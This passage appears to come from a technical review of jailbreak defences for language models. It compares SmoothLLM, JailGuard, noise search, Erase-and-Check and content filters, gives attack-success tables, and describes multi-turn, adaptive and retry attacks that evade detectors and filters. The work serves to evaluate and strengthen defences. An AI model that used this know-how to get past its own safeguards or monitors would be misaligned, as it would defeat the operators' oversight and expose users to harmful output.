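The sixth defence monitors whole conversations, so Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 conversations in which an attacker pursued a harmful goal over four turns. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of them, and the monitor flagged only 12% of the successful ones. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts, complied in 75.7% of these conversations. Such conversations are a problem for JailGuard and noise search because they may contain no single message that the model would refuse. The detector would have to disturb the whole conversation, which neither team tested.

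### Did SmoothLLM make Phi-4 less safe?

With SmoothLLM, successful attacks on Phi-4 rose from 24 to 38 out of 100 (p ≈ 0.03). Pratap and colleagues suggest that swapping characters preserves a prompt's meaning but disrupts its spelling, and that the model learned to refuse harmful prompts by their surface form. A strongly aligned model still refuses the altered text, while one already close to complying may start to do so. If this is right, changing more characters should widen the gap between attack success with and without SmoothLLM on such models. The researchers propose that test but didn't run it.

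The vote could explain part of the rise even if the swaps had no effect. Suppose Phi-4 answers 32 of the prompts three times out of four and always refuses the rest. A single run then gives 24 successes on average. A majority vote over ten unchanged copies gives 29 or 30, because voting turns a likely answer into a nearly certain one.

The result could also be due to chance. The table is based on 30 comparisons with the undefended models, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple testing, so one result with p ≈ 0.03 isn't surprising.

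The runs also seem to have differed in ways unrelated to the defences. Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter only decide whether to block a prompt. As described, neither changes the text that reaches the model, so neither should raise attack success. Yet attack success rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with Erase-and-Check, and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter. Pratap and colleagues count 11 cases in which a defence backfired, five of them with these two filters. Random variation in the models' answers or in the judging may be responsible, and whatever the cause, it could have affected Phi-4 as well.

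Repeating the undefended runs would show how much the results vary from run to run, and voting over unchanged copies would isolate the effect of voting. Until someone does both, the Phi-4 result is a good reason to check whether a defence does harm before using it, but weak evidence that character changes weaken refusals.

### What the search side can answer

The audit tested defences that used fixed settings rather than searching for a disruption that works on a particular prompt. SmoothLLM swapped 10% of the characters in each of ten copies and took a majority vote, so a prompt that drew four refusals still counted as a successful attack. An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers, and three people checked a subset. The audit included almost no harmless prompts, so it provides little evidence on whether stronger disruptions would spoil ordinary requests.

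In a survey by Lin and colleagues, embedding noise drew refusals more readily than character changes did. Their noise search caught most of the successful jailbreaks from PAIR and over half of those from AutoDAN-Turbo, although both attacks produce fluent prompts.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a disturbed embedding need not match any word, so it can disrupt the model's processing without changing the story. If the model still represents the request as harmful, as it did with the role-play prompt that Chua and colleagues measured, noise might restore the refusal.

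But the two teams tested different prompts. Pratap and colleagues group PAIR with the token-level attacks, so its high detection rate doesn't contradict their conclusion. The fragility argument also applies better to PAIR's prompts than to publicly shared ones, which have often worked for many requests and on several models, so they may be less fragile. Noise search did noticeably worse on AutoDAN-Turbo, whose strategies are more varied.

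### An experiment to decide between them

Granite and Phi-4 would be the models for testing whether noise search can distinguish the audit's jailbreaks from harmless prompts in the same style. They are the only two models that answered any of the audit's prompts without a defense in place.

1. Run the 100 prompts several times without a defence. Keep those that usually obtain a harmful answer, provided the model refuses the same request when asked plainly.
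2. Collect harmless role-plays and hypothetical scenarios of similar length.
3. Find anchors for each model using other attacks, so that the audit's prompts play no part in tuning.
4. Run noise search on both groups, then random character swaps, then unchanged copies, with the same number of tries and the single-refusal rule.
5. Adjust each method to the same false-alarm rate on the harmless stories and compare detection rates.

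The unchanged copies are an important control. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a jailbreak may fail on one of fifty repeats even without disruption.

If the audit's explanation holds for all disruptions, noise search will flag the jailbreaks hardly more often than the harmless stories. If Lin and colleagues are right, it will flag most of the jailbreaks and few of the stories. It might also flag most of both, which would confirm the dilemma. Granite answered 56 of the prompts, which is enough to distinguish a detection rate of 50% from 5%, but not from 60%.

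### Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector it must evade. Zhang and colleagues tested four of JailGuard's disruptions on 200 attack prompts, then on versions of those prompts adapted to mislead the rule that picks which sentences to disrupt most.

| Disruption | Original prompts caught (%) | Adapted prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted replacement | 90 | 84 |
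| Targeted insertion | 84 | 82.5 |
| Random replacement | 82 | 80 |
| Random insertion | 80 | 78.5 |

Targeted replacement lost six points, but random replacement, which doesn't use the rule, lost two on the same prompts. Misleading the rule therefore accounts for about four of the six points, or half the advantage from targeting. Targeted insertion kept its whole advantage.

This was a mild test, because the attacker adapted each prompt to only one part of the detector and didn't revise it after seeing the result. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test the tuned mixture, JailGuard's default. They don't say how many adapted prompts still got harmful answers. Prompts that no longer worked would make the detector look better, because JailGuard also flags prompts that draw only refusals.

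Lin and colleagues adapted two attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, to run against the defended model. PAIR's success rates against noise search were still only 0% to 4%. The table gives AutoDAN-Turbo's success rates before and after adaptation.

| Defence | Vicuna (%) | Llama 2 (%) | Qwen 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 31 | 60 |
| SmoothLLM | 52 → 52 | 24 → 28 | 53 → 49 |
| RESTA | 44 → 48 | 20 → 25 | 49 → 46 |
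| Erase-and-Check | 37 → 50 | 14 → 23 | 34 → 41 |
| Noise search | 26 → 33 | 10 → 17 | 29 → 30 |

Noise search still had the lowest attack success rates, from 17% to 33%. The rise on Llama 2 matters more than it appears to, because the attack succeeds only 31% of the time there with no defence. Noise search prevented 68% of those successes before adaptation and 45% after it.

On Qwen 2.5, the adapted attack succeeded less often than the ordinary one against SmoothLLM and RESTA. An attacker who knows the defence can fall back on the ordinary attack, so a well-adapted attack should never do worse. Either the results vary by several points from run to run, or the adaptation was weak. The paper doesn't report how many attempts the attacker had or how much it knew about the search, including the anchors. The 17% to 33% is therefore best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

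In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which gives little reason for confidence.

### What ten attempts can do

An attacker that can keep trying may not need to know much about the detector. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested this on defences that add instructions to the prompt or check the answer. They first ran 300 harmful requests from a fixed benchmark, then gave an attacking model ten attempts at each.

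| Defence | Qwen 2.5, fixed (%) | Qwen 2.5, ten attempts (%) | Llama 3.1, fixed (%) | Llama 3.1, ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Safety reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Marking the prompt as data | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Both, plus a check of the answer | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

The attacker's first attempt did about as well as the fixed benchmark, so nearly all of the rise came from trying again. Seeing the model's replies helped only a little. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with the strongest defence, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and 41 when it knew only that each attempt had failed, compared with 11 for the fixed benchmark.

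On Llama 3.1, the marking defence was twice as easy to defeat as the reminder when the attacker could retry, although the two performed equally well against fixed attacks.

Nobody has run this test on a searched disruption, but it matters because even a good detector can miss one of many attempts. If a detector catches 90% of working jailbreaks and an attacker sends ten different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. At a detection rate of 99%, it is still about 10%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but real ones often resemble each other.

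Retries also give the defender information, because the same attacker would set off about nine alarms. A service that limits accounts after repeated alarms could stop many attackers before the tenth attempt. The detector should also store and reuse its verdict on a flagged prompt, because the disruptions are random and testing the same prompt again gives it another chance to pass.

A realistic evaluation would let the attacker revise each attempt using the detector's response, and would report attack success after one attempt, ten attempts and more. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per request on a single consumer graphics card. A search with dozens of tries would take longer, but testing this on a small model would still be feasible.

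### What disruption adds to ordinary filters

Many services already check prompts and answers with a filter, so the practical value of a disruption detector depends on how many more jailbreaks it would catch. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six filters against ten attacks on seven models, using complete systems with one check before the model and another after it. The table shows how the filters handled plainly worded harmful requests and harmless requests on the same topics, and how long they took to check a prompt and its answer.

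| Filter | Harmful requests flagged (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96 | 6 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI moderation | 77 | 5 | 0.46 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 6 | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 97 | 12 | 40.67 |
| OpenAI's o3 as a judge | 99 | 14 | 7.22 |
| PromptGuard | 100 | 100 | 0.22 |

Xin and colleagues report that at least one of six filters could detect nearly every attack. But one of the six was PromptGuard, which also flagged every harmless request, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Llama Guard is a fairer benchmark. It missed between none and 48% of the attack prompts, depending on the attack and the model. These figures include prompts that the model itself refused, so some of the missed prompts would have done no harm.

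Filters are vulnerable to adaptive attacks too. Xin and colleagues ran TAP against a small open model behind OpenAI's moderation filter. TAP succeeded 28.4% of the time when it ignored the filter and 88.3% when it accounted for it, compared with 97.6% with no filter. The successful attacks needed an average of 2.5 rounds instead of 1.8.

Neither Xin and colleagues nor the JailGuard and noise search papers measured how many of a filter's misses a disruption would catch, and that number can't be calculated from separate detection rates. Suppose a filter catches 90 of 100 jailbreaks and a disruption detector catches 65 of the same 100. The 65 could all be among the 90, so that the second detector adds nothing, or they could include all ten that the filter missed.

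A filter classifies the text, while a disruption detector relies on the protected model's tendency to refuse, so a prompt that evades one may not evade the other. Mildly harmful requests will probably pass both.

Bayoumi and colleagues report overlapping failures in other defences. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that defeated the marking defence also defeated the safety reminder, which they take as a sign that the two fail together. The link was moderate, because the reminder failed about 60% of the time overall, and the overlap would be about the same if the failures were unrelated. Even so, combining the two input defences lowered attack success on the fixed benchmark only from 20.3% to 18.3%. Adding a check of the answer lowered it to 9.7% and required one short extra run of the model.

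A disruption detector that needs dozens of runs should be compared with an output filter, which checks the answer using little compute. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should take the jailbreaks that pass both the input and output filters and count how many the search catches. The evaluator should then lower the output filter's threshold until it adds as many false alarms as the search does, and check whether it catches as many of those jailbreaks.

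The result will also depend on which prompts are searched. Bayoumi and colleagues first built a version of their defence that protected only the prompts a classifier found risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. A search run only on prompts flagged by a similar classifier would miss the jailbreaks for which a second detector is most useful. Searching every prompt the classifier passes would cover them, but would take nearly as much compute as searching every harmless prompt.
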